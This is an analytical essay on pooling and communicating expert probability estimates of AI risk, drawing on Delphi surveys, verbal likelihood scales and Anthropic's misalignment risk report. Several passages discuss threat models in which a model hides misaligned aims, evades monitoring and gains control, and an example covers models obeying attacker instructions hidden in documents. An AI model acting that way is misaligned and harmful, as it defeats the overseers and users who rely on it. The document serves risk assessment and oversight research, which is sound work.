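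The main argument for publishing only a consensus is that individual answers let interested parties pick the one they like. A company could quote Clara, and its opponents could quote David. An organiser can largely prevent this by fixing the pooling formula before anyone answers and publishing the pooled result beside the individual answers. Fixing the formula in advance also stops a developer from calculating both 12.6% and 1.8% and reporting the one it prefers. Privacy is harder to protect. In a panel of 16 staff, colleagues may guess from a written reason who said 25%, even under a codename, so the organiser may have to edit some reasons before publishing them.

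### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi procedure, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective mitigations. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy.

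Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, both fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

These figures are linear pools with equal weights. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the mean on dangerous capabilities, which shows how much the mean might vary across samples of similar experts. The interval doesn't directly show how far apart the experts were, but because about 120 people rated that risk, its width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. A hypothetical panel in which three-quarters of the members say 6% and a quarter say 68% would fit these figures. Its mean is 21.5%, its logarithmic pool is 13% and its median is 6%.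 If the real answers were similarly skewed, the number of risks above 10% would depend heavily on the team's choice to report means.

In discussing their study's limits, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe, and that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on severity. They also suggest that the averaged distributions reflect uncertainty about how large the harm would be, rather than whether it would occur, but an average can't show that. If the average probability of catastrophe is 20%, every expert may have said 20%, or a fifth may have been certain of catastrophe and the rest certain there would be none.

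The summaries omit most of the disagreement about severity. The first takeaway in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", which is attributed to experts only in the next sentence. MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the same averages as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". A reader would think that about a fifth of the experts had predicted a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but none of them had been asked to choose a single severity level.

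MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the answers correctly but reduces each risk to two numbers, its average severity on a scale from 1 to 5 and the probability of at least "substantial" harm. Its worked example gives the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The average severity is therefore 2.55, and the chance of at least substantial harm is 50%. A risk with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 35%, 0% and 15% would appear at the same point on the chart, although it is three times as likely to be catastrophic.

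The experts' comments suggest some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. One expert counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities, while another was thinking of AI helping novices with cyber and biological weapons. The published comments aren't linked to individual experts, so readers can't match these reasons to probabilities. But the team has put its data online, so anyone with some statistical skill can calculate the spread that the summaries leave out.

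### Belief and Plausibility

Publishing individual probabilities still doesn't show how much each expert knows. David might say 25% after years of relevant tests, or because he had to give a number despite having hardly any evidence. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two more quantities. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

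In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. As many as four sides might have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If the person assumes that the unseen sides have the same proportion of stars as the seen ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty of catastrophe, N for certainty of no catastrophe and I for ignorance. The die has (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Then

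Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with complete information | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no information | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

People with very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1% could come from (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's 25% from (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). The two groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that they meant this, because nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence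 is on each side, which would add very little work to any survey of experts.

The formula for turning the three numbers into a probability is less convincing. It leaves out I, so an expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, say (0.001, 0, 0.999), gets a probability of 100%. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes is at least as natural. That would raise the die's probability to 5/12 and give the expert with almost no information a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. The three numbers therefore don't determine a probability, and an analyst should ask for it separately.

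Combining several experts' judgments requires another choice of rule. Dempster's rule, which is for independent evidence, multiplies each of one expert's three numbers by each of the other's. The products of one expert's C and the other's N are conflict, because the two experts' evidence is contradictory. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products so that they sum to one. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. Applying these rules to Clara and David widens the range of possible answers further.

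| Method | Result | Hospital with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.6% | Disconnects the records |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.8% | Leaves them connected |
| Dempster's rule, no ignorance | 0.03% | Leaves them connected |
| Yager's rule, no ignorance | Belief 0.03%, Plausibility 25% | Can't tell |
| Either rule, if the rest of each expert's view is ignorance | Belief 25%, Plausibility 100% | Disconnects the records |

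Lohn acknowledges that these strange and varied results are an important shortcoming, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxes. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about and assigns a Belief of 100% to a tumour. The rule's defenders can reply that multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives the same absurd answer, because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each doctor instead assigns 10% to ignorance and scales the rest down, the Belief in a tumour is only about 1%. So the rule is much safer if experts admit some ignorance, but an analyst can't count on that.

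### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, have the more basic objection that a hospital given a range must still either disconnect its records or leave them connected. If it disconnects them, it acts as if the chance of a leak were above 5%. Bayesians can also represent ignorance without Belief and Plausibility, by using a probability distribution that shows how far new evidence should move an estimate, as when the hospital weighed its own test attacks against the developer's figure. Lohn replies that analysts can rarely justify the structure that probability distributions impose. This is a fair criticism of some distributions, but choosing exact values for C, N and I takes just as much guesswork.

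Defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that people have to act, but deny that acting requires a single probability. They represent uncertainty as a set of probabilities, such as every value from Clara's 0.1% to David's 25%. Someone with that range might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays €100 if a leak occurs, and sell one for €25 or more, but refuse to trade at prices in between. No combination of trades at these prices would guarantee her a loss. Belief and Plausibility can sometimes serve as the ends of such a range, but Lohn warns that they may not be valid bounds once an analyst has combined conflicting expert judgments.

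The hospital could use several rules to decide with a set of probabilities. Disconnecting its records costs €50,000 and a leak would cost €1 million, so the expected loss from leaving them connected runs from €1,000 using Clara's estimate to €250,000 using David's. Under a worst-case rule, the hospital should choose the option with the smaller maximum expected cost, which is disconnecting. Under minimax regret, it should choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the extra expected cost compared with the best choice had it known the right probability. The maximum regret is €49,000 for disconnecting and €200,000 for staying connected, so it should again disconnect. If David had said 8%, the worst-case rule would still favour disconnecting, but minimax regret would favour staying connected, because the maximum regret from doing so would be only €30,000, compared with €49,000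 for disconnecting. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. With Clara's and David's original estimates it allows both, so the hospital could choose on other grounds, such as which decision would be easier to reverse.

The hospital could also weight the two ends of the range. It should disconnect if it gives David's end more than about 20% of the weight, but a Bayesian would point out that such a weighting is equivalent to a single probability above 5%.

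The worst-case rule works badly when a high Plausibility reflects a lack of knowledge. A regulator that applied it to a Plausibility of 99.7% would pay for protection against almost anything that experts couldn't rule out. Wide ranges between Belief and Plausibility are also nearly impossible to test. Events given a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% could happen half the time, or one time in fifty, without showing that the experts were wrong. A developer that reports Belief and Plausibility should therefore also publish each expert's probability, because readers can eventually check those against what happens.

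## Stating the result in words, numbers or capability thresholds

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food safety assessors have all written rules for wording a panel's estimates in the sentence that most readers will see. Each group has tied ordinary words to published ranges of probability, called likelihood bands. The best-known scales come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and ICD 203, a US directive on analytic standards for intelligence agencies.

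| | IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not ("roughly even chance" in ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Almost impossible, 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US intelligence community's scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an IPCC report can correctly call a 5% chance either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The other two scales have bands that don't overlap, which leaves less choice of term.

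None of the three scales would work for catastrophes without changes. ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, and the other two have only one, so they describe 1 in 200 and 1 in a million with the same words. A developer using one of these scales would need to add a band for each factor of ten below 1%.

The three bodies also deal differently with weak evidence. IPCC authors rate how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, then combine the two into a confidence rating from "very low" to "very high". They normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high. ICD 203 keeps confidence and likelihood separate, and analysts may not put both in one sentence. EFSA asks its assessors to include as many of their doubts as they can in the probability itself, and to report that the assessment is inconclusive if they can't give any probability.

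### How people read the words

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered the need for a scale in 1951, after his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". An official asked him what that meant, and Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

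Publishing a scale for probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences from IPCC reports. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as too high and "very likely" as too low. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also contained the numerical range.

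Numeric ranges help readers most when they appear right beside the terms they define. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 probability terms. With no key, 32% of interpretations on average matched the standard. When the range followed the term in brackets, 66% did. Putting the range in a pop-up note, or the whole table behind a link, made no substantial difference. Even with the brackets, about a third of interpretations were wrong, but a key on page 20 of a risk report would probably achieve very little.

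Harris and Corner (2011) found that people interpret the same verbal term as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability for a global catastrophe than for a leaked record, even when the author means the same probability in both cases.

Admitting uncertainty, which authors sometimes fear will lose them their readers' trust, reduced that trust only slightly in the five experiments reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020). The 5,780 participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell mostly when it was stated in words. A numerical range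 did little harm. The figures were measurements from fairly neutral sources, though, so readers may react differently to a company's estimate of the danger from its own product.

### Why words do not multiply

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: a model has a hidden aim, it gets past the monitoring, and it then gains control of something dangerous. An analyst calls each step "unlikely" given the ones before it. On the ICD 203 scale, the chance of all three is between

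0.20³ = 0.8% and 0.45³ = 9.1%.

Suppose a harm requires three independent events, each rated "unlikely". On the US intelligence community's scale (ICD 203), where "unlikely" means 20–45%, the probability of harm is between 0.8% and 9.1%. On the IPCC's scale, where it means 0–33%, the probability is at most 0.33³ = 3.6% and could be zero. On EFSA's, where it means 10–33%, the probability is between 0.1% and 3.6%. A hospital that acts when the probability reaches 5% can decide using the IPCC's or EFSA's scale, but not ICD 203's. If the analyst hasn't named a scale, the hospital can't calculate the range.

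The analyst can't replace the calculation with a rule such as "three unlikelies make a very unlikely". On the ICD 203 scale, combining three "unlikely" steps can give a result anywhere from just below the lowest band to within "very unlikely", depending on the probability the analyst had in mind at each step.

Chains of reassuring steps have the opposite problem, because each extra step makes the conclusion weaker. Three steps that are each "likely" on the ICD 203 scale give a conclusion with a probability between 17% and 51%. Authors easily miss this when they write in words, because a conclusion seems likely when every step leading to it is likely.

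### The argument of the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 report divides the risk from misalignment into harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, harm from unknown misalignment that is "pervasive" (it would show up across a wide range of inputs), and harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is the product of how probable the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what fraction of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

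Anthropic supports the argument with these eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and from the unknown context-dependent kind, is likely to be mitigated.
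6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Stating the claims separately is much better than giving a bare verdict, because an outsider can disagree with a particular claim. Mowshowitz, for example, accepts claim 3 under Anthropic's definitions but rejects claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment has gone undetected, Anthropic probably hasn't mitigated it either. He also rejects claim 7, because ruling out eight routes to disaster provides little evidence about the routes nobody listed.

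Mowshowitz discusses definitions from the report's definitions section. They cover terms such as "severe", "known" and "coherent", but none of those he discusses gives a probability range for "unlikely" or "low", so readers have to supply their own.

Claims 3 and 6, which rate the first and last factors for pervasive misalignment, show how much the choice matters. On the ICD 203 scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The scale has no "somewhat likely", but if it means the same as "likely", Anthropic would fail to prevent 20–45% of the harm. Multiplying the two factors gives 1–9%. With the IPCC's ranges, the product is at most 3.4%. The reader still has to multiply either figure by the expected harm, but one who thinks undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment would probably end in catastrophe could arrive at a risk of several per cent. Hardly anyone would call that low for a global catastrophe.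 Anthropic's staff surely have much smaller numbers in mind, but the words don't rule out the larger ones.

Part of claim 5 is a chain of the reassuring kind. The argument is that a model bent on harm would need many attempts, that some of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. If each of the four steps is "likely" in the ICD 203 sense, given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is between 9% and 41%. For the conclusion to be "likely" on the same scale, each step would need a probability of about 86%, which is "very likely". The evidence may well be that strong for some of the steps. (Harm could also fail to happen for other reasons, such as the model's incompetence, so the chain gives a lower limit on how safe the company is.)

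Claim 3 has a different structure. Its four supporting claims are separate lines of evidence for one conclusion, so they can strengthen each other. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds, two of the lines would each by themselves bring her down to 30%, and the other two would each bring her down to 40%. If they are independent, she can multiply the odds:

3/7 × 3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.082,

which is a probability of about 7.5%. That counts as "very unlikely" on all three scales.

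But the lines of evidence aren't independent, because they rely on claim 1. If models could hide their reasoning and actions well, Anthropic's failure to see misalignment in tests or in earlier models would mean much less. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with claim 1, as Mowshowitz notes. Suppose that in that case the evidence would be worthless and the analyst would be back at 50%. If the chance that claim 1 is false is 20%, the bottom of the ICD 203 band for "unlikely", the probability of misalignment is

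0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 16%.

At 45%, the top of the band, the probability is about 27%, which is no longer "very unlikely" on any of the three scales. The starting odds here are invented, and someone who started at 5% would end much lower. Still, the strength of claim 3 depends heavily on what "unlikely" means in claim 1, and readers need the number behind that word more than almost any other in the report.

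METR described its October 2026 review of this part of the report (Jurkovic et al.) as relatively lightweight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. This agreement is reassuring, but its extent is hard to know because one side could mean 0.1% by "low" and the other 3%, which differ by a factor of 30.

Journalists and bloggers also had trouble with the ratings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists misalignment among the "smaller hazards", in contrast to catastrophic harms, although Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less conviction, but according to METR, Anthropic had argued in February that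 this risk was "very low". These are ordinary mistakes, but it would be harder to describe a 0.3% chance of global catastrophe as a smaller hazard.

### One label for likelihood and confidence

Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk stayed in the same band from October 2025 to April 2026. Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October, and Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February. In its April report on Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, the company judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Without the last six words, readers would not have known from the rating that the risk had gone up. If "very low" covers everything from 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have risen many times over without leaving the band.

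According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic moved the label to "low" in August, citing uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, but also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

The company's best guess might have risen from, say, 0.1% to 0.3%, or it might still be 0.1% with a much wider range around it. Readers need to know which, whether they must decide today or could wait for more tests.

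In Anthropic's defence, extra uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose an analyst's median for the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 0.2%, and her uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The probability she should act on is the average, which is 0.11%. If the range widens to between 0.01% and 1% and the median stays the same, the average rises to 0.27%, because the high values add more than the low ones take away. She could then report that her median hasn't changed and that the risk has more than doubled, but readers would need both the median and the average to understand her.

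If Anthropic raised the label for some other reason, such as caution, then "low" is partly a safety margin. That may be a sensible policy for the company, but a regulator who adds her own margin will count the caution twice without knowing it.

Mowshowitz agrees with the move to "low", but points out that claim 8 would have required it anyway. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Someone comparing the February and August labels therefore can't tell whether the label changed because of the cybersecurity incidents or because of the rating in claim 8.

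The same report also raises the rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", for a more straightforward reason. Anthropic corrected its February rating after finding that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. This correction reflects something the company learned about its safeguards, but in a list of ratings it looks just like the change for misalignment.

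Either the IPCC's rules or ICD 203's would have separated a change in likelihood from a change in confidence. Anthropic could have written that a catastrophe was still very unlikely, and in the next sentence that its confidence had fallen from high to medium. But "medium confidence" is about as vague as "low risk". *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates three things people mean by confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how far new information could move the estimate. A developer can put numbers on the last two by reporting the spread of the panel's answers and asking the panel where it expects its estimate to be in six months.

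Labels without ranges also make errors harder to resolve. Before its June correction, the Mythos 5 card had "low" in a summary where the body had "very low". Both labels looked plausible given the evidence, so a reader who noticed the contradiction could not tell which was wrong.

### Reporting thresholds instead of risks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report whether a model has reached a capability threshold in their frameworks, which is a claim about what the model can do. They mostly avoid rating the overall risk.

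In principle, a capability threshold is easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, because laboratories can test what a model is able to do. In practice, the tests rarely settle whether a model has reached the threshold, and developers have introduced answers between yes and no. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had not reached the critical capability level for cyberattacks but had passed an "alert threshold", a lower level that Google sets as an early warning. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model met its definition of High, though it had no definitive evidence that it did. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them.

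"We cannot rule it out" expresses a decision that the probability is too high to ignore, although it sounds like a report on the evidence. It has to mean this because, strictly speaking, nobody can rule out anything. How high is too high depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose extra safeguards would cost a developer €5 million in lost sales and annoyed customers, and would prevent €100 million of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should treat the model as dangerous if the chance that it has the ability is above 5%. A second developer that built the same safeguards for its previous model might pay only €1 million to apply them again, so its threshold for preventing the same harm would be 1%.

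Suppose two companies each estimate a 3% chance that their model is above a capability threshold. The first announces that its model hasn't reached the threshold, and the second announces that it is applying safeguards as a precaution. A journalist comparing the announcements would conclude that the second company's model is more dangerous, but it is probably the safer one to have on the market because it has the safeguards. The meaning of the "precautionary" label will also change as safeguards get cheaper, since developers will apply them at lower probabilities.

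Precautionary treatment is often right because it lets a developer act without resolving a question that it can't resolve in time. Anthropic gave this reason for holding Opus 4.6 to a higher reporting standard, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". But a hospital or regulator with its own threshold also needs the probability that the model has the ability, so reporting only the treatment is not enough.

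The wording may influence readers even when the probability behind it is the same. Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether they would advise a friend to try a medical treatment. When told there was "some possibility" it would help, about nine in ten said they would. When told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only about a third did, although people took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. A developer can likewise choose between "we cannot rule out that the model has this ability" and "we have no definitive evidence that it does", which lead readers toward opposite conclusions.

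Reporting whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also leaves out most of what determines the harm. Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". METR thought it plausible that they had, but both considered the catastrophic risk low.

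Two assessors can disagree about whether models have probably crossed a capability threshold and still give similar estimates of the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the models have crossed the threshold and 0.1% if they haven't. An assessor who thinks there is a 40% chance that they have crossed it will report "probably not crossed", with a risk of 0.46%. One who puts that chance at 60% will report "probably crossed", with a risk of 0.64%. METR's term "plausible" could describe either view, so it does little to distinguish them.

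Developers can also change the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's test for novel biological and chemical weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. The test is now whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new test. The new wording is more specific, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable primary scenario. But he expects developers in general to adjust a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anyone comparing "not reached" across reports has to check that the threshold hasn't changed, whereas probabilities of the same defined harm could be compared directly.

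### The charge of false precision

Despite these advantages, no major developer leads with numbers. The usual objection is that a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement when it is somebody's impression. Readers may forget where the number came from, put it into a spreadsheet and trust the output. Kent met the same resistance at the CIA, where he divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who wanted odds, and "poets", who thought odds misrepresented what they knew.

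The strongest evidence against stating probabilities in words rather than numbers comes from forecasting tournaments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the bands that verbal scales imply, including the scale for US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information the verbal scales would have lost.

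The result undermines the general claim that judgments about complicated human affairs are too imprecise to state as numbers. But the questions resolved within months or a few years, and the forecasters had plenty of practice, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.3% chance. Sometimes the correct answer is "I don't know".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals read scenarios with the chances stated in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, although critics had feared that numbers would make decision-makers reckless. The critics were partly right about the people making the estimates. When the professionals had to assess the chances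 themselves, answering in numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among those who were least accurate. This is a reason to train and score experts before publishing their numbers.

False precision comes mostly from excess digits and missing ranges. "0.327%" would be absurd, and "0.3%" alone may mislead, but "somewhere around 1 in 300, and two of our twelve experts would say 1 in 50" conveys no more than the panel knows. Words can be falsely precise too. When a company moves from "very low" to "low", it implies that it can tell the two apart, and readers can't test whether it can. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims" about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A developer that uses only words can never be proved wrong, which may be one reason to prefer them.

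People who prefer words to numbers have a good case when the experts have no basis for a number. If half a panel refuses to answer, or the answers range from one in a million to one in three, an average would hide the refusals or the disagreement, and that is the most important finding. Under EFSA's rule, which seems right here, assessors report that the question is inconclusive and don't use a reassuring adjective in place of an answer.

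### A layered statement

Readers who want one sentence and readers who want to calculate can both use the same report if the developer writes it in layers. Here is how the conclusion on misalignment might look, with invented figures:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | A global catastrophe caused by our models' misalignment in the next 12 months is very improbable (about 3 in 1,000). |
| Change | Our previous estimate was 1 in 1,000. The incidents in cybersecurity tests account for nearly all of the rise. |
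| Firmness | After the tests planned for the next six months, we expect our estimate to lie between 0.05% and 1% (90% range). |
| Disagreement | The 12 panel members' estimates run from 0.01% to 2%. The median is 0.1% for our staff and 0.4% for outsiders. |
| Capability | We put the chance that the models have crossed our threshold for automated research at 40%. |
| Decision | We have kept the models in use. We would have restricted them if the estimate had been above 1%. |

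A citizen can read just the first row. An insurer can start from the 0.3%, and a regulator who trusts the outsiders more can use their 0.4%. The third row defines the range, which would otherwise have no definite meaning around the probability of a single event, and in six months anyone can check whether the new estimate fell inside it. The last row states the developer's own caution separately from the estimate. Readers may well think 1% is far too high a threshold for a global catastrophe, and they could then argue with the company about the threshold instead of the word "low".

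The headline has to include the number. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who had to click or hover to find the range did little better than people who had no range. Newspapers will also quote the first row and drop the rest. A developer could still soften the headline by describing 3 in 1,000 as "remote" or "minimal", and some readers would remember only the adjective. EFSA's scientists have also warned its assessors about words such as "negligible", because they sound like a judgment on whether a risk is acceptable.

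The layers of a report can also contradict each other, as the summary and body of the Mythos 5 card did. If both gave figures, an editor who saw 0.3% in the summary and 0.1% in the body would know that one was wrong and could check the panel's answers to find out which.

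## Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence

Unless somebody kept the panel's answers, nobody can look them up to settle a contradiction between two figures. Outsiders also need these records to check a figure and to replace the part of it they disagree with.

Suppose a developer reports that its model follows about 1% of the instructions that attackers hide in documents. The hospital that reads 240,000 outside documents a year can expect 24 such instructions, and its own checks miss a quarter of the leaks. A leak would cost €1 million and disconnecting its records €50,000, so the hospital should disconnect them if the model follows more than 0.83% of the hidden instructions. The reported rate is above that threshold, so it should disconnect them.

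The 1% is the average of six experts' estimates: 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 4%. Without the last expert the average would be 0.4%, and the hospital should stay connected, so the hospital needs to know why she said 4%. All six had seen the same test, in which the model obeyed none of 50 hidden instructions, but she noticed that the hired attackers had only two hours each to write them, while a real attacker might spend weeks. The hospital's decision depends on this detail of the test conditions, which it can find only if the developer recorded every step from the test to the 1%.

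| Link | What to record |
|---|---|
| Pooled judgment | The formula and weights, when the organiser fixed them, and the result under another common formula |
| Individual judgments | The exact question, and each expert's answers before and after discussion |
| Reasons | The evidence each expert relied on, and what result would have changed her answer |
| Test results | Successes and attempts, including discarded runs, and how graders treated doubtful cases |
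| Test conditions | Model version, date, prompts, tools, safeguards, the testers' skill and time, and any sign that the model recognised the test |

Real conclusions are harder to trace to their evidence. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, and Mowshowitz quotes some of the tests behind that judgment. Experts used the model on two research scenarios. In the one about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the one about rare earths, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

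Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a feasibility score of 5 next time would change the verdict. In June, Anthropic already called the judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. If an expert writes before the test that a 5 would change her mind, readers can check how she got from the result to her judgment, and she will find it harder to explain a 5 away.

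### What fifty failures prove

If the model obeys a share r of hidden instructions, the chance that it obeys none in 50 independent attempts is (1 − r)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

A model that obeys 5.8% of hidden instructions would therefore still get a perfect result one time in 20, and at 95% confidence the test can't exclude any rate below that. The hospital's limit is 0.83%, a seventh as high. To rule out rates above that limit, the testers would need about 360 attempts without a success. (A handy approximation for the upper limit after n clean attempts is 3/n.)

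The 5.8% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Someone who thought every rate equally likely before the test should now expect a rate of 1/52, or about 1.9%. The five experts who said 0.6% or less must therefore have relied on something besides the 50 attempts, perhaps on results for earlier models. That may be sensible, but if the earlier models had a filter that this one lacks, their estimates lose most of their support. A reader could discover this only from the experts' written reasons.

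The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers invented five attacks and ran each one ten times with small changes, and those changes never affect whether an attack works on this model. The testers then have only five independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 45%. "0 of 50" means little unless the developer also reports how many different attacks the testers tried.

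### Errors that more attempts do not remove

Suppose a tester gives a model a one-line prompt and no tools, and asks it to break into a network. The model fails in all 5,000 attempts, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 0.06%. A criminal who gives the same model good tools and lets it learn from its failures might succeed in 30% of attempts. The 0.06% is very precise, but it applies to a setup that hardly anyone needs to know about. Developers should report how much work went into the prompts and tools, and how much the last round of that work helped. If the last day of work raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, another week would probably raise it further.

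Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on its abilities. Running the same tasks again would not have helped, because METR needed harder ones. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Readers who want to rely on that judgment should know that it was based only partly on the tests, and also drew on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

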